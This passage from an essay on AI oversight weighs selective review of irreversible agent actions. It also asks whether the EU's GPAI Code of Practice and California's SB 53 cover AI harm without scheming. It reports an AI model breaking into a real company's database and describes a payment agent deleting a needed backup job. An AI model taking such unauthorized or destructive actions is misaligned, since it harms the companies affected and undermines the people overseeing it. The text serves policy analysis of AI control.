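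These are good reasons not to make people approve everything, but much weaker reasons to skip restore drills or give an agent access it doesn't need. Selective limits can also require fairly little labor. Suppose an agent makes a million changes a year and 2% of them are irreversible. At 15 minutes each, reviewing every change would take about 140 full-time reviewers, while reviewing only the irreversible ones would take three. With 40 million changes, the figures are about 5,600 and 110. The saving depends on software that can tell which changes are irreversible, which a company would also have to test. Even so, selective review gives up much less than capping the agent's agency or using only AI that has none.

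### Do European rules cover harm without scheming?

European rules can cover harm from AI that isn't scheming, although their definition of loss of control doesn't mention over-reliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the safety requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

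The Code defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Under the Code, this risk may emerge from misalignment, deception, self-replication and several other sources, all of which concern the model's aims or abilities. The word "may" suggests that unlisted sources could count too, so the definition doesn't require scheming.

It is less clear whether the payment company's accident would qualify. Staff could shut down the agent at any time, but arguably they could no longer reliably direct it. Stix and colleagues advise against reading "reliably direct" so broadly that it covers every agent that disobeys an instruction. They point out that the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. The collapse of payments at several hundred banks might well have such an impact.

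The Code gives developers a more straightforward reason to consider such accidents. Loss of control is one of four risks that need particular attention under the Code, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers must also look for others, such as major accidents and threats to critical sectors. An honest mistake could cause either. Incident reporting deadlines also apply regardless of motive. BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a two-day deadline for cases where a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

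The main practical difficulty is that the Code applies to model developers. The company that built the payment agent's model might assess it carefully and still not know that a customer's reviewers were approving changes in under a minute.

### California's SB 53

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers some harm without scheming but appears to leave out ordinary mistakes. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the California State Assembly's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), begins with a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. A frontier model must also have done one of three things:

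- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the deaths and damage as an alternative to these kinds of conduct, but the Assembly's analysis describes them as a threshold that applies to every kind of conduct listed.

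The phrase about human oversight applies only to cyberattacks and crimes, not to over-reliance in general. With a reviewer's approval, the payment agent deleted a backup job that it believed was a duplicate. That is neither an attack nor, on any ordinary understanding, a crime, so the phrase wouldn't apply however little thought the reviewer gave the deletion. The agent didn't evade anyone's control either. A billion-dollar accident of this kind would therefore probably fall outside the definition.

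However, an AI can do the kind of thing the clause on cyberattacks describes without scheming. Claude Mythos 5 did so when it broke into a real company's database while treating the internet as a simulation, although the known harm was far below the threshold.

SB 53 also covers activity inside AI companies, where the reviewers' scenarios take place. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. According to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, they must also publish safety frameworks that describe their internal governance and incident response plans, and update them every year. A framework can meet these requirements without showing whether reviewers still catch problems.

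Carlucci and colleagues found that current rules in both places generally don't require the operational figures that would show this. They recommend that regulators regularly request these figures. Developers would publish only totals or redacted versions, because a full list of gaps in monitoring or exceptions to security rules would help an attacker. An auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, would see the complete data in confidence.
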